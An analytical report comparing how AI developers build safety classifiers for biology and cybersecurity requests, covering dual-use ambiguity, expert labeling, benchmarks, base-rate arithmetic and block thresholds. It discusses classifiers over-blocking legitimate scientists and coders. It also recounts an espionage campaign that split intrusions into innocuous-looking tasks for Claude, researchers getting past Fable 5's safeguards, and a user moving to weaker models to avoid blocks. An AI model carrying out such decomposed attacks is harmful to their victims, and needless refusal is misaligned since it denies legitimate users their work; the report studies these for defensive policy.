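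An incident in June 2026 showed how hard this rule is to apply. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the US government to impose the restrictions that took Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's rule, the researchers had obtained little that attackers couldn't already get.

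But Anthropic learned this by running the same task on other models afterward, while a classifier has to decide as the user waits. If someone asks Fable 5 to check a program for flaws, the request looks the same whether the program contains a simple mistake or a vulnerability that no other model would find. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier to block what the Amazon researchers had done, even though it considered the work routine defense, and accepted that the classifier would also block ordinary coding requests more often.

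BioTIER's line does not move in this way. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. If biology had a rule like Anthropic's, a developer might see little point in refusing most of them. Marshall and colleagues instead want all developers to refuse the same questions, so that nobody can get answers by switching to a more permissive model. They also note that they did not check whether the answers were correct, so a weaker model's answer may be much less useful to an attacker than a stronger model's.

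The line between harmful and legitimate requests looks steadier in biology partly because the people who drew it chose a fixed one. That choice makes sense because finding a software flaw lets the software's owner fix it, while explaining how to produce a pathogen does not make anyone immune.

Comparing an outside group's proposal for biology with a company's working policy for cybersecurity is also a little unfair. Anthropic's own line for biology is much cruder than BioTIER's. Even after the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

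For Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests by what the user wants to do and biology requests largely by field. The company says it wants biologists to use the model, so it had good reason to adopt finer tiers for biology if they were easy to apply. It may need more time, since it narrowed the biology block once within two months of launch. But its practice gives little support to the idea that biology has ready-made tiers between classroom questions and weapons work.

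### Requests that look alike

Safeguards are most likely to make mistakes when a harmful request closely resembles a legitimate one. Three such pairs show what information a developer would need to tell the two requests apart.

The notes to Gleave's interview give the example of a rootkit and a device driver, which share some components. If a request describes the whole program, the text is usually enough to tell which one it is, because only a rootkit is meant to hide an intruder. Anthropic prohibits rootkits regardless of who asks. If a request is only for a shared component, the text is not enough. Knowing that the user writes drivers for a living would help a little, but seeing the rest of the program would help much more.

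Even the full text of a request for help with a penetration test is not enough to show whether it is legitimate. Suppose someone asks for help getting into a hospital's patient records. The hospital may have hired her to test its defenses, or she may be planning to extort it, and she could use the same words either way. Knowing who she is isn't enough either, because a qualified tester can attack a hospital that never hired her. The request is legitimate if the hospital agreed to this test of this system. That fact lies outside the conversation, but it is fairly specific, and the hospital could confirm it.

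Security experts can at least recognize when they lack this kind of information. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), a study of how models respond to cybersecurity requests, three experts reviewed 300 candidate requests and kept 150 on which they all agreed. They classed 50 as benign, 50 as high-risk and 50 as ambiguous. The ambiguous requests often left out who had authorized the work or what the target was.

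Frequent disagreement among experts would be direct evidence that the line between harmful and legitimate requests is unclear. The two datasets can't show how often experts disagree in each domain, because BioTIER and *Same Request, Different Boundary* both kept only items on which the reviewers agreed. The cybersecurity team dropped half of its candidates, but that figure can't be read as the rate of disagreement, because the team also dropped requests for other reasons, such as unnatural wording.

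The text of a request about antibiotic resistance, which Gleave put in his middle tier, can show whether the work is hazardous but not why someone wants to do it. A nurse's question about how resistant bacteria spread through a hospital is clearly harmless. If someone asks for help making a dangerous bacterium resistant to the drugs that treat it, the work is hazardous, but the person might be a medical researcher who wants to learn which mutations doctors should look out for, or someone planning an attack who wants an infection that doctors can't cure.

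Here too, it would help if the developer could check whether the user works at a hospital or university and whether a safety committee has approved the project. But nobody can settle the question the way the hospital can for the penetration tester, because a committee can approve an experiment without knowing what someone will later do with the results.

Even the scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet program ultimately meant to produce biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had asked a model for help and explained the purpose of the work, they would have misled it without meaning to.

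Medicine has many more pairs like this. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it can't easily separate beneficial from harmful biology.

Legitimate research may also overlap with BioTIER's most dangerous set, Catastrophe Avoidance, which includes a topic on changing which cells and hosts a virus can infect. In the national security publication War on the Rocks, a bioengineer describes a biotech company that redesigned the protein coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain to treat conditions such as Huntington's disease. The bioengineer notes that this work resembles what someone might do to change which organ or species a harmful virus attacks. If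 a developer read the BioTIER topic broadly, its model would refuse to help the company as well as an attacker.

### Deciding without knowing the purpose

A developer who can't tell why someone is asking can ignore the stated purpose and judge the content of the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this because attackers can lie about their purpose. It rates each request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and technical complexity. The first two concern harm, the next two concern benefit, and technical complexity affects both.

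Under this approach, the honest tester and the extortionist get the same response to the same request. That response will be wrong for one of them, so the developer tries to choose the less harmful mistake. Developers could use the same approach for biology requests. It would favor refusing a request from BioTIER's most dangerous set, where the possible harm is enormous and few people have a legitimate need. The choice would be much less clear for research on viruses or toxins, where both the harm and the benefit can be large.

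The security company Irregular proposed a different approach in 2024. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* recommends that developers consider four things:

- **Harmfulness.** Some dual-use requests are much more likely than others to come from attackers. Someone who wants to encrypt most of a computer's files in an unusual way is more likely to be writing ransomware than protecting their privacy.
- **Technical complexity.** Material from an undergraduate course is easy to find elsewhere and useful to many people. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most of the people who need it work for organizations that a developer can verify.
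- **The user's history.** A new user who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive research.
- **Timing.** An exploit for a vulnerability that became public yesterday is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most people repaired years ago.

Irregular also points out that developers have options besides simply answering or refusing. They can answer and monitor the user, answer only after verifying the user, or refuse and keep monitoring them.

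The first three considerations apply fairly well to biology, and Irregular expects complexity to be useful there too. Timing applies less well, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous can stay useful for decades. Developers therefore have fewer chances to relax restrictions on biology requests over time, but also less need to keep revising them.

In one of the few direct comparisons between the domains, Irregular says that dual use is a problem in biology as well but is "especially prevalent" in cybersecurity. That supports Gleave, but Irregular makes the remark in passing and gives no evidence for it. The remark may also be about how many requests are dual-use, not how hard each one is to judge. Cybersecurity could easily have more ambiguous requests even if those in biology are harder to judge.

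### When the harm is spread over many requests

A serious attack in either domain usually takes many requests. Irregular notes that a harmful task can consist of steps that each seem harmless. A safeguard that judges each step separately may allow all of them.

Looking at all the requests in a project together can help a developer tell attackers from legitimate users. Suppose an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as a legitimate user to send each request. One such request is weak evidence, but thirty of them, if independent, multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 1.2³⁰, or about 237. If attackers and legitimate users send the same requests, the ratio is 1, and the developer learns nothing however many requests it sees.

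Anthropic has disclosed real cases close to each of these situations: an espionage campaign in 2025 and a group of biology projects in 2026. In all of them, the users hid their identity, their location, or the purpose of their work.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, tested stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

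The attackers' system divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers mostly used standard tools that penetration testers also use. As with the hospital test, a safeguard that checked one task at a time would have had no way to determine from the task whether the target had agreed to it.

The campaign as a whole looked much less like ordinary security work. Claude was working against several organizations at the same time, and at its busiest it made thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organizations. If it had still been in doubt, it could have asked any of those organizations whether they had agreed to a test.

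The biology cases were harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic described five projects by working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. The classifiers detected dangerous content in two of them. One scientist asked for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and the classifier blocked the request. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked that work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with its weakest models, which Anthropic believes provided mostly clerical help.

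The other three projects mostly got through. One user drafted an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. It was for research on genes that help poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The researchers planned to weaken a virus by removing one of these genes, which is partly why the classifier allowed the work. But anyone who learns what such a gene does could also use that knowledge to preserve or strengthen the gene.

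The last two projects were about venoms and toxins, and the scientists presented them largely as drug research. The classifier let most of this work through by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these scientists were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

Some of the projects were more worrying because of who the users were and where they worked. The chikungunya research, for example, was planned for a military institute. Yet even after investigating, Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

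Seeing the whole project was therefore enough to identify the espionage, but not to determine whether the biology projects were harmful. One reason is that the espionage campaign was breaking into other people's computers while Claude was running it, so Anthropic could identify and contact the victims. The biology projects produced plans, analyses and grant applications, and any harm would come later, in a laboratory that Anthropic can't see. Until then, a vaccine program and a weapons program could send many of the same requests for months.

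Anthropic similarly concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. It had already taken much the same position on high-risk cybersecurity work, which it expects to block until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

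The contrast would probably be less sharp in a larger set of cases. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it may be more willing to publicize an intrusion once it is sure a crime took place. Cyber projects can also mix legitimate and criminal work. The September report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. Anyone who saw only the work behind those flaw reports could have mistaken the extortionist for an honest researcher.

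### Where biology's line is cleaner

At the most dangerous end, harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can refuse to help anyone make a virus spread more easily without first finding out who is asking, as Anthropic's classifier did with the chikungunya application. Only a few legitimate researchers will lose out. Some cybersecurity requests, such as writing ransomware, are just as plainly harmful, but a developer who blocks the most dangerous cyber activities will also block things that defenders do regularly. Even in biology, the requests that can be refused this way are probably a somewhat smaller group than BioTIER's most dangerous set, because that set overlaps with gene therapy.

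For other requests, the evidence does not show that harmful ones are easier to tell from legitimate ones in biology than in cybersecurity. In the middle range, where professional researchers work, it may be harder. A developer deciding whether to help with a penetration test needs to know only whether the system's owner has authorized it, which the owner can confirm. For research on a dangerous pathogen, the developer needs to know what people will eventually do with the results, which nobody may be able to predict.

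This weakens the first step of Gleave's argument without overturning his conclusion. Clear tiers let developers refuse the worst biology requests with confidence, but don't settle how to handle requests about virology or toxicology. Anthropic has so far avoided that problem by blocking most of the field, which works only as long as developers can accept turning away the scientists who work in it.

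## The expert knowledge each domain demands

A developer that wants to stop turning away virologists has to know which virology requests are safe to answer. It needs experts to write the policy on what to block, label the example requests that train and test a classifier, and judge whether an answer the safeguards failed to block would have helped an attacker. Cyber safeguards need experts for the same jobs, but AI developers already employ people who understand attack code, and those people can check many of their judgments by running the code.

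### Finding qualified people

Biologists are plentiful. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. But most of them will never work with a dangerous pathogen, and even virologists know mainly their own specialty. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting failed experiments. Three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The questions are deliberately tricky, but the score suggests that a developer could not rely on one virologist to judge every virology request soundly.

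Writing the policy on what to block takes especially rare knowledge, because the writers have to know which steps toward a biological weapon hold attackers back and which only sound alarming. Marshall and colleagues developed BioTIER's risk categories with specialists from RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and MIT, but still describe them as partly subjective. In cybersecurity, Gleave thinks that what counts as offensive is mostly public knowledge, so a policy writer can start from that. He expects edge cases to be the main difficulty.

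A cyber policy probably needs more upkeep, at least if its limits change whenever other models improve, as Anthropic's do. But tracking other models takes less expertise than it might seem, because the developer can give them all the same task and compare the results.

Labeling biology requests can take scientific work. Fourteen specialists wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. In 46 of the tasks, they hid a hazard in the attached data, and a labeler has to transform the data, compare it with something else or draw an inference from it before the hazard becomes clear. Security labelers may have to take a program apart, which is also slow, but they can then run it to check their conclusions.

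AI developers are software companies, so they have engineers who can read exploit code and security staff who protect the company's own systems. They are less likely to have a virologist on staff. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER, which suggests that they find it easier to buy some of this expertise from outside. But Gleave, discussing chemistry on The Cognitive Revolution, said that a safety team with few resources might need chemists to sort its training examples and never get around to it.

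### How often experts agree

Even qualified people disagree about cybersecurity requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks built around vulnerabilities in existing software. In each task, a model has to write a proof of concept, a small demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. Three security experts, with more than five years' experience on average, rated how far a correct answer would take someone toward a working attack, from 1 (it only shows that the flaw exists) to 4 (it does all or nearly all of the attacker's work).

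Two experts gave the same task the same rating only 52.5% of the time. When the team grouped ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and ratings of 3 and 4 as risky, two experts agreed 82.4% of the time. So in roughly one comparison out of six, one expert would have allowed a request that the other would have blocked. Gleave may be right that people broadly know what is offensive in cybersecurity, but experts still disagree about individual requests.

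This kind of disagreement limits what a developer can learn from a test. Saebo and colleagues used the majority's rating, or an average when there was no majority. If a classifier's output differs from that rating, it may be a mistake, or it may match the rating of an expert in the minority.

Biology has no comparable published figure. BioTIER's reviewers kept only questions on which they agreed. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, two people agreed on 90.5% of 200 model responses, but they were deciding whether the model had refused, which is much easier than deciding whether it should have. It is unclear whether biologists agree about danger more often or less often than security experts do.

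Security experts can test whether their ratings mean anything. Saebo and colleagues asked two AI models to develop working exploits, with and without proofs of concept. On tasks rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 15 of 27 attempts without a proof of concept and 26 of 27 with one, while MiMo V2.6 Pro improved from 21 to 26. On tasks rated 3, the two models improved from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18 successes out of 24, respectively. The team found that the proofs of concept became much more useful between ratings 2 and 3, which is where it had drawn the line between safe and risky.

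To check biology labels in the same way, researchers would have to hand people the answers and see who could make a pathogen.

### Questions too dangerous to publish

Gleave would publish much of a set of cyber questions that models should refuse, but he warns that an attacker could learn what to try from a similar list for biology. The people who build these tests already make this distinction. Saebo and colleagues published their code online, while Marshall and colleagues release BioTIER only on request, to developers and to organizations with a record of AI safety research. A student with a new idea for a classifier could therefore start work on cybersecurity right away, but she would first have to persuade someone to trust her with the biology material.

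Secrecy also makes published results harder to use. For safety, Marshall and colleagues withheld the name of the dangerous topic on which most models answered every question. That was probably wise, but outside researchers can't look into why the safeguards failed on that topic or check later whether developers have fixed them.

According to Gleave, independent researchers also lack good examples of requests a model should not refuse, and this slows work on fixing safeguards that block too much. Harmless biology questions would be safer to publish than dangerous ones, but the most useful examples are close to the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse. A large enough collection would show attackers roughly where that boundary is.

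One advantage of a secret test is that developers can't easily train their models on it. If the questions are public, a model may score well because it has seen them before. Marshall and colleagues worry about this even with restricted access, so they held back some questions to detect it. Saebo and colleagues have a partial remedy for cybersecurity. In most of their tests that involve breaking into a running program, the model has to retrieve a secret that the testers generate anew each time, so it can't recall the answer from training.

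Developers could get around much of the secrecy by sharing biology questions privately. Gleave favors this and thinks it should have little downside for them, at least within one country. He suspects they hesitate mainly because of the rules on sending sensitive material across borders, and because no one has much incentive to organize the sharing. He would like the Frontier Model Forum to take it on. The Forum says developers have already committed to sharing safeguards. The leading companies publish their general methods; Anthropic, for example, has described how it builds its classifiers. But a newcomer who knows how to train a classifier still has to find out which biology requests to train it on.

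The secrecy around biology examples doesn't seem to have held developers back much so far. In FAR.AI's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 resisted attacks better in biology than in cybersecurity, even though public examples are easier to find for cybersecurity. The secrecy probably hinders outside researchers more than the companies, because the companies can pay for experts or ask SecureBio for the questions.

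### Testing whether the help works

To decide which answers to block, a developer needs some idea of which ones would help an attacker. In cybersecurity, it can often find out by letting a model attack a practice system. The UK AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Experts have to build such a network, and it may be easier to attack than a real company's if nobody is defending it. But no panel has to debate the result, because it is clear whether the model reached its target.

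Saebo and colleagues did something similar with single vulnerabilities. They planted a secret in each of two copies of a program, one with the flaw and one with the flaw repaired. An exploit counted only if it extracted the secret from the flawed copy and failed on the repaired one, which ruled out attacks that worked for some unrelated reason.

The nearest equivalent in biology is a laboratory trial. The largest public one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and took more than 22,000 hours of their time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus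 and measuring RNA.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups had to work without protocols, human help or instructions on which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

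The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the central tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the team estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

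The results also aged quickly, as four frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months before the study was ready, Hindustan Times reports. Joe Torres, one of the study's senior authors, told the newspaper that the new models seem less likely to invent genetic sequences that look plausible but are wrong, a common problem in the trial. His group has planned a follow-up, and he expects models to have improved again by the time it is published.

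Researchers also can't simply run a more realistic trial. The participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, and they practiced on a harmless virus. Making parts of a biological weapon to prove that a model had helped would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to test whether companies that screen DNA orders would catch them. The team made none of the sequences, having been warned that other people might mistake doing so for weapons development.

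A cheaper option is to have people write attack plans and ask experts to grade them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Some participants planned with a model and some without, and one group first planned without a model and then revised the plan with one. Scientific experts graded the technical steps, and a separate panel estimated whether the attacker would get caught or fail for practical reasons. None of the graders knew who had used a model.

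Some of the plans that people wrote with the model contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a meaningful improvement only for radiological weapons. An answer can evidently sound expert without making a plan much better, and a labeler without the right training could easily miss the difference. Even trained scientists can struggle to write a plan that works. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its models helped people with PhDs write better virology protocols, but every protocol still contained an error that would have ruined the experiment.

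### From capability to policy

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, and the UK institute's network test used GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's cyber guardrails. Both studies therefore measured what the models could do, not how well those safeguards work.

Developers still need such results to decide what their safeguards are for. According to NTI, they use tests of biological capability when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access or monitor users more closely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their thresholds usually depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. A trial with novices therefore makes sense, although its results provide little evidence of how much a model would help a trained virologist.

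The trial's results also leave much for experts to decide. The clearest sign that the model helped was in growing cells, a routine skill that biology students have to learn. Blocking that help would hinder a would-be attacker slightly, but it would be a much bigger obstacle for graduate students struggling to keep their cultures alive. A developer might do better to allow it and block a later step that fewer legitimate users need. Experts would have to identify that step and judge whether an attacker could complete it without the model.

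In cybersecurity, a developer can revisit these decisions whenever a new model comes out, because it can rerun the tests within days. In biology, it will often have to decide before it has the evidence. It can then block too much, as Anthropic has done, or rely on experts to predict which answers will matter. Biology safeguards are harder to design because testing is slow and limited.

### A common standard

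Outsiders can't compare developers' results unless the developers report them in the same way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in drawing up *STREAM*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, and began with chemistry and biology. Gupta and colleagues note that no developer's report met all of the standard's criteria in full.

STREAM covers what models can do. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* deals with the safeguards themselves, because there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective. It makes seven recommendations:

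- Developers should test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests they block.
- They should report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs afterward.
- They should assess each major version they offer, because a company may sell one model with different safeguards on different platforms.
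- They should specify how safeguards will become stricter as a model becomes more useful to an attacker, even if it stays within the same risk grade.
- They should explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- They should set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
- If they relax the model's own restrictions for those researchers, they should add other oversight.

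GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of evidence into a judgment of whether a model's protections are adequate against a given type of attacker. It acknowledges that the plan is incomplete. Most current tests cover the model but not the account checks and later monitoring that are also part of the protection.

The call for shared benchmarks conflicts with the need to keep the questions secret, since a developer that has the questions can train on them. An outside group could keep them and test every developer's models itself. SecureBio already does a version of this, with a public tracker that shows how models score on BioTIER over time. But a few hundred questions are too few to confirm the very low miss rates that OpenAI wants in biology, and each additional question takes more expert time.

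Cybersecurity has parts of a similar standard but apparently nothing as broad. Anthropic has proposed its severity scale for jailbreaks, and Gleave says developers have started working toward a common one now that the US government is involved. *CyberDualEval* offers a public benchmark that counts both the risky requests a model answers and the safe ones it refuses. Most of GovAI's recommendations would apply to cybersecurity with little change, and a cybersecurity benchmark would be easier to share than a biological one. It could also go out of date faster if developers followed Anthropic in moving the line whenever other models improved.

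### What models can do instead

A developer with too few experts could ask language models to do the experts' work. Recent models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test on their own, while human experts averaged 22%. Gleave agrees that models make it easier to generate training examples. Models can also do some of the grading. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a model trained to recognize refusals agreed with people almost exactly as well as the people agreed with one another.

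Marshall and colleagues used models to grade the answers and to rate every question for features such as detail and practicality, which helped the team find gaps in its coverage. But the specialists wrote the questions that filled the gaps and decided which set each one belonged in.

Gleave still expects experts to sort through examples that models produce, because a classifier trained on carelessly prepared examples will refuse too much. A cautious model might label harmless questions as dangerous, and the classifier would learn the same mistake. Models are also poor judges of whether a plan would work. Anthropic's biology testers found that its models were overconfident and tended to encourage unworkable ideas, according to Hindustan Times. If such a model had to pick out answers that would help an attacker, many of the plans it flagged might be unworkable.

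In cybersecurity, developers can correct many of these errors by running the code. A developer could have one model write a proof of concept and another try to turn it into an exploit, then label the request by whether the attempt succeeded. Saebo and colleagues used a similar method to check their experts' ratings. Experts would still have to build the test systems, decide how much help is too much, and handle requests whose danger depends on who owns the target.

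In biology, models can produce thousands of labels, but only an expert can check them quickly. Better models will therefore probably reduce the need for experts faster in cybersecurity than in biology, where developers needed more outside help to begin with.

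## How rare harmful requests are and why that matters

Even if a developer trains a classifier on thousands of requests that experts have labeled correctly, nearly everyone it blocks may be innocent, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon or a break-in. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in biology than in cybersecurity, so a blocked biology request is less likely to be harmful. But biology also has far fewer users whom mistaken blocks could inconvenience.

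### From error rates to precision

The base rate is the share of all requests in a domain that are harmful. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. If the base rate is low enough, even a classifier that makes very few mistakes will have low precision.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that detects malicious computer commands, explains why rarity matters with a medical example from the researcher Stefan Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. If doctors test a million people, about 100 have the disease, but almost 10,000 healthy people also test positive. Even if the test finds every sick person, only about 1% of the positive results are correct.

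Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision of any classifier. Let b be the base rate, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. Then harmful requests that it blocks make up b × c of all requests, legitimate requests that it blocks make up (1 − b) × f, and

precision = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

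For more than half of blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier's false positive rate has to be lower than roughly the fraction of requests that are harmful multiplied by the fraction of those it catches. If one request in a million is harmful, the classifier can wrongly block no more than about one legitimate request in a million, even if it catches every harmful one.

The team that studied malicious commands had this problem too, with far more false positives than it expected. It advised against tuning the software to eliminate them all, because the software would then miss real attacks, and recommended having analysts review the alerts. An AI developer can have analysts review stored traffic in the same way, but no analyst can read a request while the user waits for an answer.

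Developers can instead have a small classifier pass suspicious requests to a better one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If the probe missed no harmful requests, they were about 18 times as common in the traffic sent to the larger classifier as in all traffic. Even then, a base rate of one in a million would rise only to one in 55,000.

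### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1 million are about biology and 20 million are about cybersecurity or coding that resembles it. One of the biology requests is harmful, and so are 2,000 of the cyber requests. In both domains, a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. It blocks none of the other 79 million requests.

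| Each day | Biology | Cybersecurity and nearby coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million | 20 million |
| Harmful requests | 1 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| False positives | about 1,000 | about 20,000 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | about 9% |
| Misses | 0.05, or one every 20 days | 100 |

Although the classifier is equally accurate in both domains, it blocks about 1,000 innocent people for each harmful request it catches in biology, compared with about ten in cybersecurity. If a developer banned everyone whose request triggered the classifier, most of the bans in cybersecurity and almost all of those in biology would be mistaken.

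Yet biology has only a twentieth as many false positives in total as cybersecurity. If checking each blocked request takes five minutes, about ten reviewers working eight-hour days could check all of those in biology, while cybersecurity would need nearly 230. Because harmful requests are so rare in biology, each blocked request is weak evidence of misuse, but there are few enough for people to review them all.

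If the developer widens the safety margin until the classifier blocks 5% of legitimate requests in each field, it blocks 50,000 biology requests a day, or 0.05% of all the developer's traffic, and 1 million cybersecurity requests a day, or 1%. Gleave's claim that developers can use a wide margin in biology rests on this arithmetic. Many of the blocked cybersecurity requests come from the programmers who provide much of the revenue.

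The wider margin should also catch more harmful requests. If it raises the share caught from 95% to 99%, the developer goes from missing one harmful biology request every 20 days to one every 100 days, and from missing 100 harmful cybersecurity requests a day to 20. Each additional harmful request caught adds about 1.2 million false positives in biology and about 12,000 in cybersecurity. The wider margin adds fewer false positives overall in biology, but it also prevents far fewer misses. It is more worthwhile there than in cybersecurity only if a missed biology request does at least 100 times as much harm as a missed cybersecurity request.

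### What an average over all traffic hides

A developer that reported only the overall figure could truthfully say that its biology safeguard blocks just 0.05% of legitimate traffic, even though a biologist who sends 40 requests a day would have two of them blocked.

Published figures also leave it unclear how often safeguards flag biology queries. In December 2025, the system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of all queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the team did not report separate figures for people who work in those fields. The system flagged one biology query in 20 if biology made up 1% of the traffic and accounted for all the flags, but only one in 2,000 if the flags were spread evenly across subjects.

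A small random sample is no better, because it may contain too few conversations about biology to give a useful error rate for biologists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version that Anthropic tested on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If 1% of those conversations were about biology, the sample contained only 50 of them.

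Developers can avoid this by reporting errors separately for legitimate requests that are close to the decision boundary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did so for cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the classifiers they tested, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of harmless prompts about security. An average over all of Google's traffic would have been close to 0.3%, since most people never ask about security.

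### When to block

How suspicious a request has to be before a developer should block it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of a false positive, and M the cost of a miss. If the developer allows the request, it can expect to lose p × M. If it blocks the request, it can expect to lose (1 − p) × B. It should therefore block when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as

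p ÷ (1 − p) > B ÷ M

The developer should block a request when the odds that it is harmful exceed the loss from blocking a harmless request divided by the loss from allowing a harmful one.

To continue the worked example with more invented figures, suppose that a false positive costs $1 in annoyance and lost business. Most misses in biology cause no harm, but if one in a million contributes to a disaster that costs $10 trillion, the average miss costs $10 million. Suppose the average miss in cybersecurity costs $5,000.

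In biology, the developer should then block any request with odds of harm above 1 in 10 million. The average biology request in the example has odds of about 1 in a million, so the developer should block requests by default and allow only those less than a tenth as likely to be harmful as the average, such as a question copied from a school exam. In cybersecurity, the threshold is 1 in 5,000 and the average request has odds of 1 in 10,000, so the developer should allow requests by default and block those at least twice as likely to be harmful as the average.

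Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would have made users in every other field wait too.

Under the same rule, Anthropic could later allow many more biology requests without deciding that misuse had become less dangerous. Its researchers rewrote the classifier's instructions to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. A classifier that better recognizes a patient's question about lab results can assign the question much lower odds of harm, which may fall below even a very strict threshold.

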